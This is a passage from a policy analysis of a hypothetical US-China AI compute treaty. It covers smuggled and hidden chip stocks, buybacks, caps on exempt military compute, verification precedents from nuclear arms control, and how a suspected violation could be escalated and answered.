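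New production is harder to deal with. Epoch AI's median estimate of past smuggling into China is 660,000 H100e, more than a single purchase of 500,000 would have removed. Huawei's chips add a source that American export controls don't cover, and Semafor reports that some of China's biggest technology firms have been rushing to get them. A buyback makes sense only once inspectors are in the factories, including the Chinese ones. Before then, the two governments would be paying to remove chips while new ones kept arriving.

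### What ageing does to the price and the danger

Waiting could make the missing chips cheaper to buy back. Astral Codex Ten reports that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 per cent a year. If resale prices fell at the same rate, the $12.9 billion purchase would cost about $6.3 billion after two years and $2.2 billion after five.

Some older chips got more expensive in 2026. In June, James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. Rents for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Buyers who could not get newer chips had turned to old ones. A deal that restricted the supply of new chips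 could have the same effect for years, so a government should not count on old chips getting cheaper if it waits to buy them back.

Even if the price fell, the chips might not be less dangerous. Suppose again that half of a hidden stock fails every five years, or about 13 per cent a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level each year. After one year at that pace, the surviving chips could do 2.6 times as much as the whole stock could at the start. Algorithmic progress would have to slow to about 15 per cent a year for chip failures to cancel it out. Plan A tries to slow this research, but nobody knows whether regulators could slow it that much.

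Scher and colleagues also argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. 500,000 unmonitored H100e therefore remain a risk even if the declared data centres have grown, and it would be a mistake to cancel a buyback because of that growth alone.

Ageing does help in another way, because a government that will never sell its chips may still need to buy some. On the same assumption about failures, a project with 500,000 H100e would lose about 65,000 in its first year. It would need more than 300,000 replacements to stay at full strength for five years, and it could not get new ones with inspectors in the factories. It would have to stockpile spares before the deal, repair broken chips or buy from the same brokers as everyone else. A standing offer to buy chips would make those spares scarcer and more expensive, and every large anonymous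 order would be more likely to reach someone who could earn a reward by reporting it. The project's other possible source of spares is its own armed forces, whose exempt chips a buyback does not cover.

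## How far could exempt military compute be cut?

Exempt military chips could supply a covert project with much more than spares. A government could hide diverted chips among them, or use the exempt chips themselves for forbidden training. Cutting the exemption would reduce both risks, but a government that demands cuts from its rival has to make them too.

### Why armed forces want secrecy

AI has many military uses. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a January 2025 order that the next administration revoked, named logistics, military capabilities, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. For China, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists unmanned systems, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare", which means influencing how an enemy's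 leaders, troops or public think.

Some of this work needs secrecy more than the rest. An inspector who saw a targeting system's training data could learn which vehicles it recognises, and the inspector's own army could then disguise its vehicles. A code-breaking agency could lose its access as soon as the other side learned which cipher it was attacking. A rival would gain much less from knowing how an army schedules deliveries of spare tyres.

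Weapons research may be the hardest case. In a scenario from an OpenAI paper on international security, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, and missile submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find, might no longer be able to hide. A government working on such a sensor would want to keep inspectors away from it, while its rival would badly want to know about the work. The researchers would also want the most capable AI they could get, which would give them a reason to exceed the deal's capability ceiling.

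A deal could let armed forces run approved models in secret while still holding them to the limits on training, but it would be difficult to check that they complied. Friedman points out that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying, and thinks Chinese leaders might prefer weaker AI under their own control to a deal that constrained military development. He also expects Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and others to bargain over exemptions, so the exempt total could grow well beyond what Washington and Beijing first intended.

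### What an exemption could hide

Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical in which China cheats and uses the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed to train "some maximally dangerous military AI". An exemption would legally add to that stock. It would also conflict with the scenario's rule, as described by the AI Futures Project, that all AI research becomes public, because a military laboratory that trained its own models would publish nothing.

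MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is stricter and makes no exception for armed forces in its main text. Its 16-chip limit applies to everyone, and the uses it singles out for protection are civilian ones, such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, which a code-breaking agency would find very hard to accept.

If, for example, a deal exempts 1 per cent of the world's 200 million H100e, 2 million go uninspected, four times the stock of the covert project under the dam. Cutting the exemption to 0.1 per cent leaves 200,000 uninspected. The table uses the toy model from earlier, with one year of lab work left and no leaked research. It pessimistically assumes that the cheating side holds the entire exemption and uses all of it for forbidden work.

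| Share exempt | Uninspected H100e | Years to TED-AI on exempt chips alone | Years with 500,000 hidden chips added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 million | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.5% | 1 million | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 21 | 8.5 |
| 0.01% | 20,000 | 103 | 10.5 |

If 500,000 chips may already be hidden under a dam, cutting the exemption from 1 to 0.1 per cent gains five years. Cutting it again to 0.01 per cent gains only two more, because by then most of the danger comes from the hidden chips. The first cut is therefore worth a lot of bargaining. The second is worth much less, unless inspectors have already ruled out a large hidden stock.

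A large exemption also makes missing chips easier to explain away. Suppose 800,000 H100e remain missing after a buyback. If Beijing is allowed to hold 2 million without reporting them, it can say that all the missing chips are in military bunkers. An exemption of 200,000 would cover only a quarter of them.

More efficient algorithms would make any exemption more dangerous. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion points out that if both governments knew how to build superintelligence on a small stock of chips, the deal would survive only if each chose not to build it. Governments would have to fear misaligned AI far more to make that choice than to sign a deal with working checks.

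### A numerical cap

Under the simplest limit, each government would tell the other how many exempt chips it holds and promise not to exceed an agreed total. Each government would reveal only the rough scale of its military computing and could keep the chips' locations and uses secret. The United States and Russia accepted something similar for nuclear weapons under New START, exchanging figures on their deployed missiles and warheads twice a year.

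A declared number by itself provides little assurance, since a government that hides chips can also lie about how many it has. But it commits the government to a figure that intelligence agencies can test. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 70 megawatts before cooling. If a bunker declared to hold that many drew 200 megawatts, the government would need to explain the difference.

The cap should be a fixed number of H100e rather than a percentage. If the world's compute grows 100-fold between 2029 and 2033, as it does in Plan A, 1 per cent of the 2033 total would be around 200 million H100e, as many as the whole world had in 2029. Armed forces would object, with some justification, that a fixed cap is unfair while civilian compute keeps growing, so the two governments would probably have to renegotiate it every few years.

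The United States and China would also have to decide whether their caps should be equal. If each could exempt 1 per cent of its own chips, the United States, with 80 per cent of the world's AI compute before the deal, could exempt 1.6 million H100e, while China, with 8 per cent, could exempt 160,000. China would probably refuse such a gap. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, and Japanese resentment of the ratio helped to end the treaty in 1936. Equal caps of 100,000 H100e would be easier to defend, though China could then exempt ten times as large a share of its chips as the United States could.

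### Smaller clusters and older chips

A limit on the size of each exempt cluster would leave the total alone but make the chips harder to use for one big training run. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. If an H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster would reach these thresholds in the following times:

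| H100s in one cluster | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | DeepSeek-R1's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 4 months |
| 200,000 | 2 minutes | 3.5 hours | 14 hours |

Under MIRI's rules, even a 0.1 per cent exemption, or 200,000 chips, would be enormous if all the chips were in one place. Splitting them into 200 clusters of 1,000 would make training on any one cluster much slower. But to assure other governments that its chips were split up, a government would have to reveal roughly how many exempt sites it has, which a rival could use in a war. The assurance would also weaken as developers got better at training one model across many sites.

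Small clusters would suit some military work. A ship or a forward headquarters can't rely on a distant data centre if an enemy may cut its communications, so it needs a few chips of its own. Sixteen H100s, which even MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would be a powerful computer for a warship.

The two governments could instead limit exempt chips to older models. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed, so 200,000 A100s are equivalent to 64,000 H100e. They also use about 80 per cent more electricity for the same work, which makes a large stock easier to notice. A rival would learn little from this limit except that the other side's secret computers are out of date. However, armed forces would dislike having outdated computers, and better algorithms might still make the old chips dangerous.

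### Counting at the gate

A stronger check would count the chips without looking at what they do. Inspectors would stand outside a military data centre and scan every server that went in or came out, as they did with vehicles at missile plants under the INF Treaty. New START similarly let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape.

The host would have to reveal where the site is and how much hardware it holds. In return, the other side would know that the exempt stock was not growing and that nobody was adding diverted chips to it. Inspectors would need a reliable opening count, which is difficult to get if the building already holds secret equipment. The host could move its servers out and back in through the gate to be counted, or let inspectors count the racks before any classified work began.

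New buildings would be much easier to inspect than existing ones. Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025) notes that the American plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. If engineers gave such a site a single guarded entrance for hardware and placed the classified work well inside, inspectors could later count the hardware at the entrance without seeing anything else. Adding such an entrance to a finished site would cost more and cause more disputes.

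Serial numbers could help stop a government from falsely claiming that its military has a missing chip, without revealing the whole exempt inventory. At the start of the deal, each government would list its exempt chips and give the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of every entry. The other side couldn't learn anything about the chips from the fingerprints, but it would notice if the list were changed later. If American officials then traced a missing shipment, they could give Beijing a serial number from it. If that chip was lawfully exempt, Beijing would reveal its entry to prove that it had been on the list from the start. If Washington still had doubts, Beijing could bring the chip to the facility's gate for inspection.

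None of this would stop an army from using its lawful chips for forbidden training. A gate count of 100,000 H100s would be correct whether the chips were analysing satellite images or training a banned model.

### Ruling out only large training runs

The next step would be to check whether these chips are carrying out a large training run. Scher and colleagues would begin all monitoring of chip use by distinguishing training from inference (running an already trained model). A United Nations brief lists the size and speed of training and inference computing among the things one party could attest to another.

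One method is for the host to divide its servers into small groups joined by slow connections. A large training run across many groups would then be very slow, because its thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results. A model answering questions usually needs only a few chips working closely together, so it could run within one group. Inspectors would check the cables once and seal them, and would never see the data that passed through. The host would reveal how it had laid out its computers and lose some flexibility, but it could keep its models and targets secret.

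The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement, which gives some reason for optimism. But the tools are not yet usable. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, explains that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them turn back on. No army would switch off its intelligence systems while it waited for them, so a deal signed soon would need a larger exemption than one signed after the tools were ready.

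The line between training and inference is also getting harder to draw. In reinforcement learning, chips spend most of their time running the model's attempts at a task, which is inference. Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that made much better use of inference could be a major risk to verification and might arrive with little notice.

A ban on training would also not stop a government from using a capable AI as a researcher. Suppose an army copies a TED-AI system from a declared data centre in 2036 and runs thousands of copies on its exempt chips. The copies design better algorithms for a hidden project, but there is no training for the check to detect. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can substantially automate AI development, a deal has to control inference as well as training, which would require more intrusive measures. Checks on training alone may therefore be adequate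 in the deal's first years but not by the mid-2030s, unless the military runs only systems that are bad at AI research.

### Moving routine work to declared data centres

Some of the work could move out of the exempt sites. Armed forces handle payroll, maintenance, medical records and recruitment, and little of this needs to be done at an exempt site. Under Plan A's privacy rule for customers, inspectors could confirm that the chips were doing permitted work without reading an army's personnel files.

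This way of shrinking an exemption gives up the fewest secrets, but it could still reveal some. A rival that could see how busy the military's servers were might notice a surge in logistics planning before an attack. The host could hide the surge by reserving a fixed amount of computing and running dummy work on any idle capacity.

Mutually assured compute destruction creates a bigger problem, because an American general would not want the army's supply system to depend on chips that need coded messages from China or that sit in Mongolia. Work that soldiers need during a war would have to stay on chips beyond the rival's reach, but work that could stop for a month without much harm could move. Moving it would remove the easiest excuse for a large exemption.

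### The submarine clause

Nuclear safeguards have a close precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons, but not from building nuclear-powered submarines. Inspectors can't follow a submarine's fuel to sea without learning military secrets. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid.

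The state must first tell the agency what the activity is and promise not to use the material for nuclear weapons while it is outside inspection. The two sides then agree on how long or in what circumstances the material will be exempt. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

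No state had used the clause when Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021 that Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Under the plan they published in 2023, the United States will sell Australia at least three submarines from the early 2030s, and Australia will later build its own to a British-led design. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. In March 2023 Australia asked the IAEA to start negotiating an arrangement under its own version of paragraph 14.

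China objected strongly, arguing that giving tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons went against the purpose of the treaty, and that all IAEA members, not just Australia and the agency's staff, should help decide the terms. Its diplomats cited an estimate that the fuel would be enough for 64 to 80 bombs, which is 1.6 to 2 tonnes at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms per bomb. Australia replied that the clause exists for this purpose. It would receive the fuel inside sealed reactors that never need refuelling, and it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the submarines.

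Other critics worried less about Australia than about the states that might follow its example. A state that wanted a bomb could announce a submarine programme, withdraw its uranium from safeguards and divert it before anyone could object. In 2018 Iran told the IAEA that it planned to develop naval nuclear propulsion.

An AI deal could borrow the reporting rule, the time limit and the promise about forbidden uses. It should also settle the terms before anyone claims the exemption, since the vague wording of paragraph 14 caused much of the Australian dispute. Chips would need tighter rules than submarine fuel, because an operator can switch a chip within minutes from analysing photographs to training a model. Someone who wanted the uranium would have to cut open a reactor and process the fuel chemically, which would take a long time and put a submarine out of service.

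The precedent is weaker evidence that great powers would accept such rules themselves. China and the United States are both nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, so paragraph 14 does not apply to their military material. But China has argued for years that other states should have a say over a rival's military exemption, and American negotiators could cite those arguments in talks with China.

### Would the accuser cut its own exemption?

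Washington could not credibly ask Beijing to go from 2 million exempt H100e to 200,000 while keeping 2 million itself. But an equal cut would hurt an honest accuser more. If China has 500,000 chips hidden under a dam, its army can give up lawful chips and still have a secret reserve, while the United States would have none. American officials who strongly suspect cheating may therefore be the least willing to accept the cuts that would help expose it.

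In 2026 American policy was to expand the military's use of AI. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, describes a January order from the Secretary of Defense to make the military an "AI-first" fighting force. The order came with a classified annex, and one passage called for systems that could swap components at commercial speed "to maintain overmatch", or superiority over any opponent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reports that the army has instructions to put AI into command and control at its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. If a deal like Plan A took effect in 2030, commanders could by then have relied on these systems for several years.

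The public evidence on China is more about aims than quantities. *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (Chan, 2026), testimony for a House committee, describes Beijing's goal as using AI across the economy and government rather than building artificial general intelligence. If China's armed forces share that goal, they mostly need chips to run models, and could accept a ban on large secret training runs more easily than a ban on all secret computing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged that China was making rapid progress in AI but lagged in advanced chips. A military short of chips might value each exempt chip more, but it would also have fewer to give up.

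Neither government's plans show how many chips its military needs, but El Capitan, the California supercomputer that simulates American nuclear weapons, gives a sense of scale. It has about 44,000 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI calculations. The United States would almost certainly refuse to let Chinese inspectors examine what El Capitan runs. A cap of 100,000 H100e would leave room for two such machines and some intelligence work, while a cap of 10,000, half of a 0.01 per cent exemption, would be too small for even one.

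An exemption of about 0.1 per cent, shared equally, therefore looks close to the lowest that either side might accept in the first years. Even that would be difficult if AI had spread as widely through the armed forces as the Pentagon intends. The two governments would probably agree first to a cap and a count of chips at the gate, because they have revealed comparable facts about nuclear weapons before. Checks on what the chips are doing would require more trust, as well as tools that are not ready. The deal could name those tools in advance and lower the cap when they pass agreed tests, so that neither side has to make the deeper cut while accusing the other of cheating.

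## Who decides, and what follows if suspicion persists?

Inspections and counts at the gate make cheating easier to detect, but detection may not deter a government that expects no penalty. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this argument in *After Detection* (1961), when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate focused on how to catch violations and neglected what to do afterwards. He argued that even near-certain detection would not deter a state that thought it could discourage, avoid or withstand the response.

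*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) sorts the possible consequences of a violation into world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, and military measures that either restore the earlier balance or go beyond it. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), he also thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect a policy it cared about more.

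Restoring the balance is a weak deterrent because a cheat who gets caught ends up no worse off than before. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the other side has to be willing to take away more than the cheat gained, and to accept higher costs and a renewed arms race.

A simple formula shows how much the response matters. Suppose a covert project is worth *G* to the government running it. The other side has a probability *d* of finding it in time and a probability *r* of responding if it does. A response ends the project and costs the cheat a further *P*. Cheating does not pay if:

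*d* × *r* × *P* > (1 − *d* × *r*) × *G*

In an earlier example, the United States had a 65 per cent chance of finding a project with 500,000 H100e in time. To deter that project, the penalty must equal about 54 per cent of the project's value if an American response is certain, and 2.1 times its value if the chance of a response is 50 per cent. Even with a 97 per cent chance of detection, a 50 per cent chance of response would require a penalty slightly greater than the project's value. Washington would deter more cheating by making its response certain than by improving its searches that much.

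### Half of a deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project scenario, calls Plan A "only half of a deal" because it has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In the scenario, a training practice ends up banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it is unsafe. The critic objects that powerful states can already get their way by bargaining, and that they sign treaties to limit what is open to bargaining.

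The critic doubts that anyone could easily add the missing procedure later. A tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. This could also stop leaders from signing the deal, because they would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for the definite danger that their main rival could cripple their economy.

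*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* defends the looser version of the plan, in which American and Chinese regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research. It says anyone could check the regulators' reasoning because the research would be public. It also invites critics to propose a better design.

That is a reasonable answer for research in declared data centres, but it doesn't help much with diversion. Evidence of hidden chips would come largely from intercepts, informants and classified images, which the public could not examine. A dispute about a dam therefore needs an agreed procedure even more than one about a training method. *Additional research for Plan A* says that further work could find more ways to deter covert projects.

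### Defining a breach in advance

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considers a narrower deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. They would also agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow.

His main reason is that technical evidence cannot settle how much doubt a government should tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. If an AI deal does not set a standard for how much doubt is acceptable, opponents of the deal can demand a stricter one whenever the other side comes close to meeting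 it.

For diversion, one part of the definition could be a limit on the size of the hidden stock. The deal would need a rule for lowering that limit as algorithms improve. Suppose the limit started at 100,000 H100e, which would need about 33 years to reach TED-AI in the toy model used earlier. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, it would have to fall to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two to stay equally safe. The last figure is close to the smallest site that they think intelligence services could probably find. The limit should also apply to all hidden sites together, or a cheat could split its chips among several.

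The other part could cover conduct, such as refusing an inspection, concealing a site from satellites or removing a registered chip without permission. Inspectors can establish these breaches without knowing what the chips were computing. An accuser could then respond to a definite breach even if it never proved that a covert project existed.

Precise definitions may lead governments to argue about the wording and lose sight of the danger. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, complained that the American debate over Soviet violations had become a quibble over "technical and legalistic trivia" when the real issue was the state of American forces. Officials who find a small breach should still ask how much time they have left to respond.

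### Who judges the evidence?

A government that judges for itself can act quickly and protect its sources, but it may not convince anyone else. Iklé thought the public had to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial. Roberts describes how American allies lost confidence in Washington's claims after the yellow rain affair. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, then failed to persuade critics that the factory had been making weapons. Roberts adds that some governments may dispute the evidence because that is easier than imposing penalties.

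Scher and colleagues want MIRI's proposed Executive Council to be small so that it can change the agreement quickly. But the veto that would let China block an inspection would also stop the council from ruling against either of its first two members.

Daley proposes that a jointly run technical secretariat compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access when something looks wrong. For sensitive tests of what the monitoring can detect, he suggests a security-cleared panel that both sides trust. The panel would keep its methods secret but release its conclusions and their range of uncertainty.

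A similar panel could judge evidence of diversion if the deal separated establishing the facts from deciding the response. The panel might report that 40,000 chips never reached their buyer and that the explanation offered does not fit the shipping records. It could not order an inspection or a penalty. China could not veto the report, and American officials would find it harder to exaggerate its findings. The panel would need some members from other countries to avoid splitting evenly, and it would be useless if either government thought the other controlled those members.

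Other governments would matter most in penalizing violations. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them. According to Scher and colleagues, superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Governments that believe this should find it easier to form a coalition.

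### Complaining in private

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, alongside the ABM Treaty, as a private channel for such disputes. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Either side could ask about an ambiguous activity without publicly accusing the other of cheating.

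This worked fairly well in the 1970s. When the Americans asked about what looked like extra missile silos, the Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and later intelligence supported that explanation. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American silos from satellites during construction, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviets admitted they were late dismantling 41 old launchers, and they finished the job within months. A public accusation might have made that admission much harder.

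The commission could not rule on a dispute or require a party to answer by a deadline. It did not resolve American complaints about the Krasnoyarsk radar, and by the mid-1980s Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger regarded it as a place where American concerns disappeared. A similar body under the INF Treaty also failed to resolve the dispute over the 9M729 missile.

An AI deal could keep the privacy and add deadlines. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has ten days to answer a formal request for clarification sent through the executive council. Answers about chips may take longer, since a government might have to question several brokers to trace one shipment. Thirty days would be a small fraction of the 11 years that a project with 500,000 H100e would need. In the meantime, satellites could watch a suspicious site for lorries leaving.

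A deadline also makes a failure to answer useful as evidence. Suppose an honest China would give a satisfactory answer within thirty days 80 per cent of the time, and a cheating China 40 per cent of the time. If American officials start at a 36 per cent chance of cheating, a satisfactory answer should lower their estimate to about 22 per cent, and a missed deadline should raise it to about 63 per cent. In the earlier model of the president's decision, leaving the deal became the best choice at almost exactly that higher figure. But honest states will sometimes miss a deadline, so an inspection is a better next step than a penalty.

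### A sequence of responses

The steps below draw on the sources and precedents in the last column, but none of these sets out the whole sequence, and the triggers are suggestions.

| Step | What would justify it | What would reverse it | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | A sign of diversion that analysts cannot explain | An explanation that the other side can check | Standing Consultative Commission |
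| Challenge inspection | A missed deadline, or independent signs pointing to one site | A full visit that finds nothing | Scher and colleagues; Daley |
| Buyback | A large gap in the count that points to no particular site | Very few chips still coming in | American purchases of Stinger missiles; Australia's gun buyback |
| Cut in exempt compute | A remaining gap that military chips could explain away | Reliable checks on what military chips are doing | New START's exchange of numbers; the IAEA's submarine clause |
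| Suspension of benefits | A refused inspection, or a hidden stock above the agreed limit | Access to the site, or surrender of the chips and payment of a penalty | Daley; Scher and colleagues |
| Withdrawal | A proven project that the host will not close, or too little time left to respond | Verified closure during the notice period | Friedman; Nitze's standard |

Both governments could carry out the buyback and the cut in exempt compute at the same time, without either admitting anything. These steps therefore need less evidence than a penalty and can begin while an inspection is still under discussion. The right to inspect should also be mutual, though the two sides may use it at different times.

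Suspending benefits is different because it affects only one side. Suspicion alone should not trigger it, however long the suspicion lasts, because an honest state could then lose its benefits for failing to prove that it had not diverted chips. Daley's example is suspending reciprocal market access. Under Plan A, China's share of the world's AI compute rises from 8 to 20 per cent by 2040, according to Davidson's figures for Forethought. The United States could also delay part of that growth by withholding chips, then release them once China complied. This would be a much smaller sacrifice for the United States than destroying data centres, so the threat would be more credible.

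The expected loss from the delay would have to exceed the value of the hidden chips. If the United States had a 50% chance of responding, as in the earlier example, the penalty for hiding 500,000 H100e would have to be more than 1 million H100e. Even that might be too little, since a government planning a secret breakthrough probably values an unmonitored chip more than a declared one.

The deadlines add up to about 15 months: thirty days for a query, sixty for the panel, six months of suspended benefits and six months' notice of withdrawal. That delay is acceptable if the project needs 11 years. But a project with 2.8 million H100e would need about three years, and if the United States then needs a year to respond, it would have to notice the diversion within the first nine months. The deal should let governments skip steps when the evidence points to a stock that large.

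No procedure could stop a US president from leaving the deal on evidence that only American officials had seen. The ABM and INF treaties let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and an AI deal would almost certainly have a similar clause. Scher and colleagues expect leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

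### Sabotage and force

If sanctions fail to stop a superintelligence project, MIRI's draft allows "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. A government would need credible evidence and, except in an emergency, would have to try other measures first. The other parties would agree not to treat such an action as a provocation.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on the threat of sabotage even without a treaty, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. thezvi calls Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction a version of the same idea. But the threat works best when everyone knows where the data centres are, because a government that thinks its site is still secret may not feel threatened.

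A strike based on circumstantial evidence could start a war over a harmless building. If there is a 36 per cent chance that China has a covert project, there is at least a 64 per cent chance that the building under the dam is not part of one. Bombing it could also flood the towns downstream. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined and the United States has not ratified, prohibits most attacks on dams that would cause severe civilian losses.

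The promise not to retaliate would probably fail when it was most needed. If China had no such project, it would say that the evidence could not have been credible and would regard the strike as an ordinary act of war. Sudan could do little to retaliate after the US strike in 1998, but China has nuclear weapons.

Cyber sabotage is less likely to kill anyone, but a government can do it secretly and may therefore act on weaker evidence. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. If China found American malware in a power station that had no connection to diverted chips, it would have stronger evidence of American hostility than the United States had of Chinese cheating.

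There is still a case for keeping force available as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a state with existing chips could break the agreement openly and race to superintelligence before others could stop it. If inspectors had confirmed a project close to passing TED-AI and Beijing refused to close it, the accuser would have far better evidence than missing chips, and sabotage might be less dangerous than waiting or racing.

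### How the accused sees it

An honest China could not prove that it had no hidden chips anywhere, but it could answer specific questions. It could present a missing shipment, or name the broker who sold it and prosecute him. If the dam's electricity output looked low, China could share turbine logs for American analysts to compare with satellite measurements of the reservoir.

Cooperation is most reassuring when a cheat would find it hard to fake. A tour of twenty sites chosen by Beijing would offer little reassurance, but a clean result would be much more persuasive if Beijing let American inspectors choose the sites and gave them access within a day. Beijing would still need to protect its secrets, and Daley proposes letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

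China would also question gaps in the American count. If the United States owned 80 per cent of 200 million H100e and could not account for 1.5 per cent of its stock, 2.4 million H100e would be missing. The same percentage gap in China's 8 per cent share would be only 240,000. The deal would not last long if it treated the Chinese gap as suspicious and the American one as poor bookkeeping.

China would also have historical reasons to see repeated demands as a pretext. In the 1990s American intelligence used United Nations inspections in Iraq as cover for spying on Saddam Hussein's government. In a 1997 speech, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had in fact hidden weapons programmes, but the speech gave it less reason to think that cooperation would get the sanctions lifted.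 Every step against a suspected cheat therefore needs stated conditions for reversing it, and the accuser has to honour them.

Daley explains how demands can keep growing even when neither side is acting in bad faith. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. The rival's officials then ask for more intrusive inspections, which make the fear of spying worse. Opponents of the deal can exploit this by presenting every imaginable way to cheat as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

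The wider deal would affect how Beijing interpreted each inspection request. Friedman thinks a deal preserving the American advantage would look to China like containment. thezvi reports a similar view from a commenter, Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. If Plan A narrowed the gap as intended, China would find an inspection request easier to accept in 2038 than in 2031, when it would still be well behind.

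Daley wants new demands for access to be based on tested evidence. One way to apply this is to close a query once the panel accepts the answer, and to reopen it only if new evidence emerges. Otherwise, the host could face the same question every year. A cheating host might exploit the rule by moving its chips into a site that inspectors had already cleared, so a camera should stay at the gate for a year or two after the visit.

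Some American officials would still suspect China even then. If they still put the chance of a covert project at 10 per cent, keeping the extra checks would be only narrowly better than dropping them under the earlier model. The two governments could review those checks at fixed intervals, and the United States would need a new finding before it suspended any benefits.
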